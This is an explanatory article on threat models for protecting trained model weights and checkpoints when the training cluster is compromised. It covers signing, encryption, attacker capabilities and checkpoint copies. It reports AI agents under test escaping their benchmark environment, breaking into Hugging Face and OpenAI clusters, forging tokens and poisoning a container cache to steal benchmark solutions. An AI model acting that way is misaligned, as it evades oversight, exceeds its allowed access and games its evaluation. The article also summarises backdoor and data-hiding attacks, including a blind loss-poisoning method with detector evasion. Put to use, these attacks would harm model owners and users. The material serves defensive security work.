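# Threat models for protecting trained models when the training environment may be compromised

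## Trained models, training environments and threat models

To train a model, engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers and a large body of data. In a long computation, a cluster of machines changes the numbers step by step until the network's predictions come close to the examples in the data. The result is a set of files that other machines can load and run. These files cost a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, so companies protect them by hashing, signing, encrypting or watermarking them (hiding a mark that lets the owner recognise a copy). Companies usually apply these file-level protections after training has ended.

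Measures such as signing a model file work against people who reach the file after training, in storage or on its way to a user, but they do much less against someone who was already inside the machines that trained the model. Judging a protection therefore requires a threat model, which states what a company is protecting, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what the company assumes it can trust. The training machines are easy to leave out of the threat model because training is over by the time anyone signs the file.

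### What training produces, and who takes part

The main product of training is the model's weights. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, describes them as parameters that determine how each feature of the input influences the output. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the example answers. At two bytes per parameter, a common choice, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes.

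During a long run, engineers also save the state of the model at intervals, so that they can restart from the last save if the process aborts. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these checkpoints can also be used for later training or put straight into an application. Human raters also score answers from checkpoints during training, they write, and the scores shape the next updates. Anyone who alters a checkpoint may therefore alter the models and applications that are built from it.

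To resume a training run properly, a checkpoint needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer is the procedure that turns each error into a change of the weights. It often keeps running averages for every weight, and storing these can make a full checkpoint several times as large as the finished model. The checkpoint also needs the configuration, which fixes the number and size of the network's layers, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model takes as input. Even good weights produce nonsense with the wrong tokenizer. Some teams also store adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a particular task. The term "model artefact" covers all of these and any other stored product of training that someone may want to protect.

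Some model file formats can run code when a user loads them. Python's built-in pickle format is the most common example, and Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against it and suggest the SafeTensors library instead.

The list of inputs is longer. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued with seven partner agencies lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as components of an AI supply chain. Software includes training frameworks, such as PyTorch and JAX, which spread the computation over many machines. Hardware includes accelerator chips, and the agencies point out that these have their own drivers and firmware, which an attacker could target. A full inventory also needs credentials (the accounts that can start a job and the tokens that open the storage) and people (engineers, data labellers, raters and the cluster provider's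 staff). Together, these make up the production environment. As used here, the term excludes the servers that run a finished model, which engineers often call "production".

### Training as a build

Software companies have worried about a similar problem for years. Before a program reaches its users, a machine combines its source code with outside libraries, called dependencies, to make a finished package. This process is called a build, and someone who controls it can change the package without touching the source code. In 2020 intruders planted a Trojan horse in the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Customers downloaded the update from SolarWinds itself, which gave the intruders a way into thousands of companies and the US government.

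In October 2023, Google proposed treating the training run as a software build and the training data as a dependency. Chaudhuri and colleagues complete the comparison by treating the framework, the code that defines the network and the datasets as sources and dependencies, and the model as the package. A base model, an already trained model that a team starts from to save money, is another input. If its maker trained it maliciously, or someone tampered with it before the team obtained it, the new model may inherit the damage.

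A build, broadly defined, is any step that turns input artefacts and some parameters into output artefacts. By this definition, a training run contains many builds, including data cleaning and quantization, which shrinks a finished model by storing its weights less precisely. Saving a checkpoint also creates a new artefact, and the code that saves it could change the weights. Treating training as a series of builds gives anyone writing a threat model a list of places to look for compromise.

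The comparison between training a model and building software is less useful for suggesting remedies. Google's 2023 post considered the two similar enough that the existing rules for secure builds needed no special extensions for machine learning, though it conceded that describing datasets and pretrained models would take more work. The white paper of the following April gives more weight to the differences. Training often involves ad hoc steps that nobody records in a central configuration, and it may span several systems. Datasets change without getting new version numbers, and they are too big for people to review after every change. Because runs are so long and expensive, many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running process, which an ordinary build system has little reason to allow.

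The cost of a training run matters most when someone suspects tampering. A software company that suspects a package can often rebuild it on a clean machine and compare the results. A company with a two-month training run would have to pay for another two months, and the results still might not match bit for bit, since Chaudhuri and colleagues say that reproducible, deterministic builds are much harder to achieve in machine learning. Reading the weights won't show whether someone tampered with the model either. Specialists can take an ordinary program apart to work out what it does, but they can only test a model on a small fraction of all possible inputs.

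### The running example

In this hypothetical case, a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model for 60 days on a rented cluster and saves a checkpoint each day. On day 61, it encrypts and signs the final file. An intruder has controlled the training machines since day 40, but the company doesn't discover this until day 75.

So the intruder was present for the last 21 days of training, and the signed file had existed for two weeks before anybody knew about the intrusion. On day 75, the company doesn't know whether the intruder copied the model, changed it, did both, or only looked around.

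### What there is to protect: confidentiality, integrity, authenticity

"Is the model secure?" is too vague to answer. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, splits it into more specific questions, including who can read information, who can change things and how, and who said it. These correspond to the three properties a protection for a model file may offer.

Confidentiality means that only people the owner has authorised can read the data. If the intruder copies the day-50 checkpoint to a server abroad, confidentiality is lost even though the checkpoint is unchanged.

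Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorization. If the intruder edits some weights in the day-50 checkpoint and the run then resumes from it, integrity is lost, even if the intruder copied no data out. A claim of integrity also needs a starting date, because a file that has not changed since day 61 may still have changed since day 1.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *authenticity* as the property that data "originated from its purported source". If a stranger uploads a different model to a public hub under the company's name, that model is not authentic, even if every bit of it arrives intact.

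### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one bit of the 140 gigabytes gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. A user who got the hash from a reliable place can therefore recompute the hash from their copy and notice any change since the company made the original hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash goes unnoticed. More importantly here, the Australian Signals Directorate points out that such checks verify data against its source and do not cover changes that someone made before publication.

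A digital signature adds a secret, a private key that the signer uses to produce a value from the file, in practice from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value. According to IEEE, a valid signature gives both integrity and authenticity, provided that the public key really belongs to the supposed signer. Where the file is stored then matters less. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) observes that one can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be confident that the signer sent it. For models, Google describes the benefit as assurance that users have the very model that its trainer uploaded, so the protection begins at the upload.

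Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can recover the contents. It keeps the file confidential as long as the attacker has neither the key nor an unencrypted copy. Many modern schemes also detect changes to the encrypted file, but encryption alone does not guarantee this. Ordinary training needs the model's numbers unencrypted because the chips have to compute with them. Trusted execution environments, which isolate code and data in hardware, aim to keep even the machine's operator from reading them. Without such protection, whoever controls a training machine can read what it is processing.

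### The parts of a threat model

Security specialists differ somewhat on what "threat model" covers. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), the standing advice for designers of Internet protocols, defines it narrowly, as a description of the capabilities an attacker "is assumed to be able to deploy against a resource" (quoted in *definitions*, 2019, a message on an Internet Architecture Board mailing list). *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for NIST, starts from selected data and models both the attack and the defence. This approach suits a trained model rather well, since the model file is what attackers want. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), also a draft, starts with a threat actor who has goals and exploits a weakness to harm an asset, meaning something of value.

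Together, these accounts supply six parts, which the table fills in for the running example. A different company might reasonably choose other entries.

| Part | What to write down | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The thing of value | The final weights, the daily checkpoints, the tokenizer and the configuration |
| Property | What must stay true of each asset | Nobody outside the company reads the weights; nobody changes them without authority |
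| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants | To own a copy, or to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs) |
| Attacker's abilities | What the attacker can do | Control the training machines from day 40 |
| Trusted parts | What must work for the claim to hold | The signing key and the machine that uses it |
| Exclusions | What the model leaves out, and why | A customer who leaks a copy that the company sold them, because contracts deal with that |

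Goals and abilities should have separate rows in the table. The OpenID Foundation (2025) separates them in the attacker model for FAPI 2.0, its security profile for logins and access rights. The model first lists security goals, such as that no attacker can force a user to be logged in under the attacker's identity. It then lists a broad set of attacker capabilities and assumes that attackers will find their own ways to use them against the goals, so nobody has to guess the attack in advance. "The intruder can write to any file on the training machines" is a much more useful entry than "the intruder might insert a backdoor", because a reader can test every property in the table against it.

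What a threat model excludes can decide its result. Arkko and Farrell, in a draft that proposes additions to Rescorla and Korver's advice, quote the best-known exclusion in that advice, which is the assumption that, in general, the computers at the two ends of a connection "have not themselves been compromised". Rescorla and Korver exclude this case because protection is extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one of the ends. The exclusion is reasonable for people who design network protocols. A company that signs its model file and checks nothing else makes much the same exclusion, because it assumes that the training cluster has not been compromised. In the running example, that assumption was false for the last three weeks of training.

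A threat model should include threats even when its author can do nothing about them. W3C asks its groups to record dependency threats, which come from technology that a design relies on but does not control. A rented cluster is one such dependency. W3C accepts "we know about this and are living with it" as a response to these threats, as long as the group writes it down.

### The trusted computing base

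The components in the row for trusted parts make up the trusted computing base. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the security claim fails when the component fails, whether or not it deserves confidence. The official definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce a security policy. Lampson's lecture slides define it more broadly as everything that security depends on, including configuration, and recommend keeping it small and simple.

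The wider definition is better for trained models. It includes everything whose failure would break the security claim, so the size of the base depends on what the company claims. A tampered training machine can ruin the model as thoroughly as a stolen key can, but the official wording would let a company leave out a graphics processor, because multiplying matrices is not a protection mechanism in any ordinary sense.

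If the company in the example claims only that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it on day 61, the base contains only the signing key, the machine and people that used it, and the public key and checking software on the user's side. The storage stays outside the base, for the reason Lampson and colleagues gave. If the company instead claims that the file holds the model its own code and data should have produced, the base includes the whole production environment for all 60 days: every training machine, the framework, the datasets, any base model, the storage that held the checkpoints, and everyone with an account that could change any of them.

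## Describing an attacker who has reached the training machines

In the running example, the intruder's only ability is to "control the training machines from day 40". That description is too loose to test a protection against. It fits an intruder who can only list and download saved checkpoints about as well as one who can start jobs on every machine in the cluster, and the two can do very different things to the model.

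A usable entry names the rights the attacker holds, the machines or storage those rights cover, and the dates. A reader should then be able to work out whether the attacker can copy the model, alter it, or act under the producer's identity, which means getting people or machines to accept something as coming from the producer. It helps to separate internal from external identity. An attacker who takes over the account a training job uses to reach storage can pass for the producer inside its own systems. To fool customers, they would need release credentials, such as the signing key or the account that publishes models.

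| Degree of control | Copy the model? | Alter the model? | Act under the producer's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to checkpoint storage | Yes, every saved checkpoint | No | No, unless the files contain passwords |
| Write access to checkpoint storage | Only with read access as well | Yes, once someone loads the changed file | No |
| Code running inside one training job | If the code can send data out | Yes | Internally, with the job's credentials |
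| Administrator rights on one node | Usually | Yes | Internally, with the credentials of every job on the node |
| Control of the scheduler or control plane | Yes | Yes, in any job | Internally, as almost any job; externally, if it holds release credentials |
| Malicious insider | As far as their role allows | As far as their role allows | Externally too, if their role includes releases |
| Cloud operator | Yes, unless a trusted execution environment prevents it | Yes, with the same exception | Externally, only if the release credentials are in the rented cloud |
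| Physical access | Often, depending on encryption | Possible, but harder | Only if a machine that holds credentials is within reach |

The rows run roughly from less control to more, but the order isn't strict, and a single severity score would hide the differences between them. An attacker with only read access can copy the whole model but not change it, while malicious code on a machine with no outside connection can change the model but may have no direct way to send it out.

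### Access to checkpoint storage

Some of the best evidence on what an attacker can do with particular access rights comes from people who attack companies with permission. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios that he and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red have carried out for clients. The scenarios show how little access an attacker needs once inside. They aren't evidence of how hard it is to get in, because all seven rely on valid credentials, such as a password left in a notebook or a token on a shared drive.

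On SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, an attacker needed only read access to the model registry (the catalogue of finished models) and the storage behind it to steal a model. Copying the 140 gigabytes of weights in the running example over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes.

To replace a model, Hawkins needed write access to the storage but only read access to the registry, so an attacker can swap the file without permission to edit its registry entry. Hawkins calls this model poisoning, although he planted code that runs when a machine loads a pickle file, rather than changing the model's answers. Someone with the same rights could presumably upload different weights instead, and a safer file format would not stop them.

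An intruder's edit to a checkpoint may not affect the training run right away. The running job keeps its weights in the chips' memory and normally doesn't read its checkpoints back, so an edit to the day-50 checkpoint enters the run only when the run restarts from that file. That may happen soon, because long runs do restart after hardware failures.

### Code inside one training job

An attacker can get code into a training job through a malicious dependency, a dataset that runs code when the job loads it, or the training code itself. In one scenario, Hawkins took the last route, using a token from a file share to change a project file in the company's code repository. The training platform then fetched and ran the file, which gave him direct command access to the machine. He writes that such machines frequently keep credentials for other parts of the training infrastructure in settings that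 programs can read at startup.

A training job has to read and update the weights, so no permission setting can stop malicious code inside the job from altering the model. The code is less certain to get a copy of the weights out, because a company can cut the job off from the internet. Two academic demonstrations tested how much malicious code can do inside a job when the attacker has no contact with it.

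*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes an attacker who supplies the training code but can't watch it run or communicate with it. In this threat model, the platform is trustworthy and isolated, and the attacker sees the model only after its owner releases it. The attacker wants the private training data, so the code hides it in the model.

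One method wrote the data into the least significant bits of the weights, the final binary digits, which hardly affect the model's answers. Two others added a term to the loss that pushed the weights towards values or signs encoding the data. The owner could mistake this term for an ordinary regularizer, which engineers add to keep a model from becoming too complicated. A fourth method worked even when the attacker could only send queries to the finished model. It added made-up examples to the training set and encoded the data in their labels. The attacker later submitted the same inputs and read the data from the model's answers.

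The models performed about as well as normal ones. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. Song and colleagues also reconstructed 17 complete face images from a model that classified faces by gender and returned only one bit per query.

These were small models by today's standards, and weights stored in two bytes have fewer spare digits. Still, one bit in each of 70 billion weights comes to 8.75 gigabytes, which is a tiny fraction of such a model's training data but enough to hold a customer database or a collection of passwords. If a company isolates its training job but then publishes the weights, it also publishes the data hidden in them.

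The second demonstration, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), describes an attacker who alters the model with even less access. The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. They know the task and the general kind of data, but little else.

Their code computes the normal loss first. It then makes altered copies of the training inputs, with the attacker's trigger and the attacker's preferred labels, and computes a second loss on those. An optional third loss trains the model to evade backdoor detectors. The training run receives the weighted sum:

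ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion

The α values are hard to choose. If the backdoor counts for too little, the model never learns it, and if it counts for too much, the model gets worse at its real task and somebody notices. The right balance depends on the data and the model, which this attacker can't see, so the code works it out during training, using an existing method for training one model on conflicting goals. It calculates the gradient of each loss (the direction in which that loss would push the weights) and picks non-negative α values, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as small as possible.

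Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the attack to plant backdoors that a single pixel could trigger in image classifiers. They also made a face-counting model secretly identify particular people, and a review-rating model treat every review containing a certain name as positive. Each extra loss requires more computation, but the code can reduce this by starting the attack only when the model has nearly finished learning.

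The paper's argument depends on nobody noticing the changed code. As some evidence for this, it reports that the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. But it concedes that someone who inspects the source can find this kind of backdoor. A company that reviews every change to its loss code is in a much better position than one that updates its libraries automatically.

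Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, treats code poisoning as a separate category and concludes that it could reach the most victims because it tampers with code that many projects share. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, explains that unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) would miss the attack because the malicious loss is meant to preserve normal training behaviour, which leaves little abnormal behaviour to detect.

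### From one node to the control plane

A node is one machine in the cluster. An intruder with administrator rights on it, usually called root access, can generally read the memory of every job there, change files and edit the local logs. In a large run, the training framework often splits the model across machines, so a single node may hold only part of it at any moment. But the node often has credentials for the checkpoint storage, where the intruder can find the whole model. The intruder can also affect parts of the model held on other nodes, because the framework combines results from many nodes at each step and false values from one can spread to the rest.

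The scheduler decides which job runs on which node. It belongs to the control plane, which also starts the jobs and gives them their secrets. On many clusters the control plane is Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers. An attacker who takes over the control plane can start a job with access to any storage the platform can reach, or replace the software in somebody else's job. Control of the platform also gives control of the nodes. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, administrative access to SageMaker was enough to get root on a machine that ran notebooks.

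The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how an attacker can move in the other direction. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that users upload. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark. They escaped from their test environment and, in Hugging Face's view, broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

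The agents got in through the service that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that made a processing worker run the attacker's code. The attacker then gained node-level access, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. This first disclosure describes two ways of running code, while the later timeline, as summarised in Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, describes one weakness that exposed sensitive files and another that let the agents run commands.

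According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and got root on at least one node. They went from running code in a single worker to having administrator-level and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Getting onto a node did not always give an agent access to the cluster. How far an agent got depended on which credentials it could reach from where it landed. One agent obtained a node's temporary credentials and could read information about that node, but the system refused its requests for the cluster's secrets. Another agent used a compromised worker to read a credential for Hugging Face's access management tool, which led to what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a cluster. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly attributes most of the agents' progress, once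 they could run code, to exposed service credentials.

The agents also acted under Hugging Face's identity. One used the company's signing material to forge an access token, then used the token to download a private file from a user's account. Agents changed a private source code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request triggered an automatic build job that ran the agents' code. According to OpenAI, the request closed without a merge, a release or a production deployment.

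Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users). It went further for its container images and published packages, verifying that they were clean. Shivam reports that the customer content the agents reached consisted of challenge solutions in five datasets.

The compromised service processed data and did not train a model, so the incident is not direct evidence of what would have happened to weights. But training platforms also load outside datasets, run several jobs on shared machines and give those jobs storage credentials. A threat model for such a platform should include an attacker's route from a dataset to a worker, then to a node, then to the cluster.

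The reassuring findings apply less well to an attacker who has reached the training machines. The owner of a published model can detect tampering by comparing the file with a copy or hash from before the intrusion, but a model halfway through training has no clean version of its next checkpoint to compare with. These agents were also apparently looking for test answers, so their leaving the public models alone is weak evidence about what an attacker who wanted to change a model could have done.

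Events inside OpenAI were closer to a training run, because its agents worked in an environment that supplied containers for both training and evaluation. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents gained root on one of its nodes and then administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. They also reached tokens for the systems that manage secrets, access rights and automatic builds. The agents carried out tasks in these containers, and the weights may well have been elsewhere. But if a model learns from its results on such tasks, someone who controls the containers can influence what it learns without changing the weights directly.

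Ten days earlier, an agent had started an attack on a shared dependency. The agent controlled a container image, which is a container's packaged software, and made an internal cache store it under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute. If a training job had fetched it, the attacker would have had code inside that job, and an engineer checking the image's name would have seen nothing wrong.

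### Insiders and cloud operators

An insider may have no more technical access than the outside attackers described above, but doesn't need to steal that access. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleged that he had deliberately attacked its infrastructure for training large language models (The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024).

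ByteDance claims that a former intern tampered with a project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company dismissed him in August. It said that he had disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business. ByteDance denied rumours of damage amounting to millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

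These are ByteDance's allegations in its lawsuit, and the company had reasons both to stress the misconduct and to play down the wider effects. If they are roughly right, someone in a junior position interfered with model training over two months. The case also adds an attacker's goal that the running example lacks. A saboteur may simply want the runs to fail, and may not care about owning the model or giving it a backdoor. That goal threatens availability, which is whether the system works when its owner needs it, and it needs its own row in the threat model.

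"Malicious insider", like "compromised environment", is too vague an entry because it covers people with very different powers, such as a data labeller, an engineer who can merge training code without a second reviewer, and the person who approves releases. The engineer can do what an attacker with code inside a job can, and a malicious change will look like ordinary work. The approver may be able to sign a bad model with the real key. It's better to list the roles and give each one its own answers.

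A cloud operator's staff may control the layer beneath the machines that the company rents. Unless a trusted execution environment keeps them out, they can read memory, copy disks or start a machine with altered software. The company's administrators might see none of this, because their logs record only what happens inside the rented machines. If the company keeps its signing key on a separate machine outside the rented cloud, the operator's staff can't sign a model as the company, but they can still alter one before the company signs it.

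### Physical access

An attacker with physical access to the machines can remove disks, attach devices or replace parts. A disk from a machine that is switched off reveals little if the company encrypted it properly and kept the key elsewhere. A running machine has the weights in memory, where a skilled attacker may be able to read them. Some published attacks can read memory even inside a trusted execution environment. Using hardware access to change a model in a way that helps the attacker is harder, but an attacker could replace a component's firmware and use it to gain administrator rights.

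Physical access tends to be local. A technician with ten minutes beside one rack has less reach than a remote intruder who controls the scheduler, even though physical access sounds more serious. The threat model should therefore state which machines the attacker could reach, for how long, and whether they were running. It should include repairs, deliveries and the disposal of old disks, since these give other people access to the hardware.

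### Rewriting the running example

Suppose the company investigates on day 75 and replaces "controls the training machines from day 40" with this entry: "From day 40 to day 75, the attacker has root on six training nodes and can read and write checkpoint storage through the training job's account. The attacker has no access to the scheduler or the signing machine."

The intruder could copy every checkpoint still in storage, including those from the 39 days before the intrusion. They could alter the training run from day 40 until it ended on day 60, as well as any stored file that the job's account could overwrite. They could also use that account inside the company's systems, but could not sign a model themselves.

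The sentence about the scheduler needs the most scrutiny. Logs from the six nodes are weak evidence for it because the intruder could have edited them. Records that the nodes sent to a separate system as events happened would be better evidence, if the intruder couldn't change them there. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours, and this intruder had 35 days. Without good evidence that the intruder couldn't reach the scheduler, the company should assume that the intruder controlled it and work out the answers again.

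The dates may also need correcting, because the first date in a company's logs may only be when somebody first noticed something. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, a researcher found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and sent probing files to the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* notes that there was no evidence that this earlier activity led to a breach.

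The end date can be wrong too, because stolen credentials keep working after the intruder leaves the machine. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache and used it to create a new administrator token. They didn't need hidden software on the server to get back in. If the intruder in the running example copied the job's credentials, rebuilding the six nodes on day 75 would not end their access to the checkpoints unless the company also revoked those credentials.

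## Finding when protection starts and which copies it misses

The company in the running example encrypted and signed its model on day 61, three weeks after the intruder got in. To find out what those measures achieved, it has to compare that date with the dates of the intrusion, then look for copies of the model that the measures never covered.

Call the trained model M, the protection P, and the time when the company applies it t. In the example, t is day 61.

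Suppose an attacker copied M from the training machines or their storage before t. Encrypting M at t produces a new file that is useless without the key, but the attacker's copy remains unencrypted. A longer key wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't have to break the encryption.

An attacker who could also write can replace M with an altered model, M′, before t. The company still believes it has M, so it applies P to M′. A signature check succeeds for any file that the right key signed, and the hash of M′ matches M′, so P(M′) passes every check without any forgery. A user who checks the signature correctly concludes that the company vouched for this exact file and that the file hasn't changed since.

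The harm can continue after t if the attacker can use the signing or decryption keys from machines they control. They could sign another altered model or decrypt each new release. They don't need a copy of the key if the service that holds it answers requests from those machines. If the company in the example is right, the intruder couldn't reach the signing machine.

A model straight out of a compromised run usually has no clean version to compare with, so M′ usually can't be checked against a trusted record of what M should have been. The argument holds only if the attacker had the right access, however. If they had no way to send data out, encrypting the model at t may still keep it from them.

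People who design these protections tend to state their assumptions. Google (2023) lists a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted version of the SafeTensors format. Its threat model assumes an attacker who has the whole file but not the keys, which is sensible for a file sent to customers. But the packaging program takes in the unencrypted weights, the master key and the private signing key. If the company runs it on a compromised training node, the intruder can get all three.

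### When the attacker arrived

If the attacker breaks in after t, say on day 65, file-level protection works as intended for the encrypted file. An attacker who finds only that file can't read its 140 gigabytes, and anyone who checks the signature will notice a change to it. But the company never encrypted the day-60 checkpoint, which holds the same weights, so an attacker who finds that copy can read them.

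The intruder in the example arrived before t and stayed until day 75, so they may already have copied or changed the model. But if they hadn't changed it by day 61, they can no longer tamper with this release undetected, because a swapped file would fail the signature check. Other thieves, such as someone who finds the file on a badly configured server, would still get only an encrypted copy. Encryption is still useful against them because the first thief may well keep the stolen copy private.

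The signature also lets investigators who start work on day 75 check that they have the same file the company signed on day 61, provided they get the public key from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Without the signature, an intruder who had planted a backdoor could swap in a clean file before anyone looked. Protection that starts on day 61 therefore achieves a little against this attacker, and it takes so little effort that the company should do it anyway.

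Now suppose the company had discovered and removed the intruder on day 50. The intruder would have left with a checkpoint from about five-sixths of the way through training, and without M. How much they would have missed depends on how much the model improves towards the end. Developers often finish with a "cooldown", in which they shrink the size of each update, and they expect the model to get noticeably better. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a cooldown over the last tenth of the training data. The 70-billion-parameter version showed no clear change in its rate of improvement when the cooldown began and no large jump in its test scores, which surprised the team because the smaller version and earlier research had shown the usual effect. A thief who leaves before the end may miss a large improvement or almost none. If they also took the optimizer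 state, they could continue the training themselves, given suitable data and enough hardware.

Removing the intruder doesn't undo their changes either, because training after day 50 would have started from whatever weights they left behind. Ten more days of training might weaken a planted backdoor, but the company can't count on that, and it would sign the resulting model on day 61. Late encryption is more useful in this case than in the actual one because it can keep the expelled intruder from getting the finished model, but only if the company has also revoked the stolen credentials and dealt with the unencrypted copies.

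### How big a checkpoint is

How much larger a resumable checkpoint is than the 140-gigabyte final file depends mainly on what the optimizer stores. The standard accounting comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on saving memory during training. *ZeRO* assumes mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but applies updates to a more precise 32-bit "master" copy of the weights. It also assumes Adam, a common optimizer that stores two running averages for each weight, the momentum and the variance.

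| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam momentum | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam variance | 4 | 280 GB |
| **Resumable checkpoint** | **14** | **980 GB** |
| 16-bit gradients, in live memory only | 2 | 140 GB |
| **Live training state** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |

Rajbhandari and colleagues' count of 16 bytes includes gradients because they are measuring memory. A checkpoint can leave gradients out, since the next training step recalculates them. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance uses to save checkpoints. It lists the saved items as including the weights, the 32-bit copy, both averages and some small items such as the step number and the position in the training data, but no gradients.

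Other sources support a figure of about 14 bytes per parameter. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the same 980 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *DataStates-LLM* (2026), Maurya, Rafique and colleagues measured a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model at 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 gigabytes of optimizer state, which is also roughly 14 bytes per parameter. But the number depends on the setup. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model because it leaves out the 16-bit weights, which a program can recreate by rounding the master copy. The Apertus team used an optimizer with an extra momentum value for each weight, which would add 280 gigabytes if stored at 32 bits.

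Sixty daily checkpoints at 980 gigabytes each total 58.8 terabytes, 420 times the size of the one file that the company encrypted. A thief doesn't need most of that. In the checkpoints that Maurya and colleagues examined, the weights and the optimizer state were in separate files, so a thief could take just the 140 gigabytes of weights from day 60, the same weights that the company encrypted the next day.

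### Where the copies are

One checkpoint a day is a low assumption for a large training run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model over roughly three months on up to 4,096 GPUs at the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The technical report gives 1.1 million steps, so the run saved about 4,400 checkpoints, or nearly 50 a day. Keeping them all would take more than 4 petabytes of storage, so a team would normally delete most of them. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports an even shorter typical interval of five minutes on DeepSeek's cluster.

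To list the copies, it helps to follow the weights through the system and record each time a program reads or writes them.

The weights begin in GPU memory, often in many copies. In one late phase, the Apertus run split the model across 32 GPUs and ran 64 such groups in parallel, so the cluster held 64 copies of the weights at once. Each node had four GPUs, so a complete copy covered eight nodes. If the cluster in the running example used the same layout, the intruder's six nodes would have held at most three-quarters of the model in GPU memory, and the intruder would have had to get the rest from checkpoint storage.

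A checkpoint usually passes through the node's ordinary memory on its way to storage, so that training can continue during the slow write to disk. Some systems deliberately keep it there. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) holds checkpoints from several steps in memory in case the newest one is damaged. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also places checkpoint data in the memory of neighbouring nodes, which makes recovery faster but gives an intruder on one node some data from another. That data records changes since an earlier full checkpoint, so it isn't a whole model by itself.

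Once a checkpoint is in storage, other teams start to use it. The Swiss centre ran evaluations on a separate group of machines with older GPUs, which an inventory of "the training cluster" could easily leave out. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to reshard a checkpoint, or split it differently to suit another number of GPUs. In six months, they found 1,870 cases for resuming pre-training, 13,080 for moving a model to another stage of training, and 19,844 for evaluation. These figures cover many models, but they show that evaluation can put weights on more machines than recovery does.

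ByteDance's engineers used to reshard checkpoints with separate jobs that downloaded each one, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new copy. Their newer system rearranges the data while loading it. ByteDance made the change to save time and storage, but it also leaves fewer files for an attacker to steal.

Some copies exist because nobody decided to delete them. Operating systems keep recently used files in memory to speed up the next read. On the Swiss machines, a software defect left these caches in GPU memory, and the engineers had to flush them before each job because training was running out of space. An intruder with root could read a cached checkpoint as easily as the original. Backups can also preserve a checkpoint for months after an engineer deletes the original.

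| Copy in the running example | When it exists | What an attacker could affect by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Days 1 to 60 | Every later training step |
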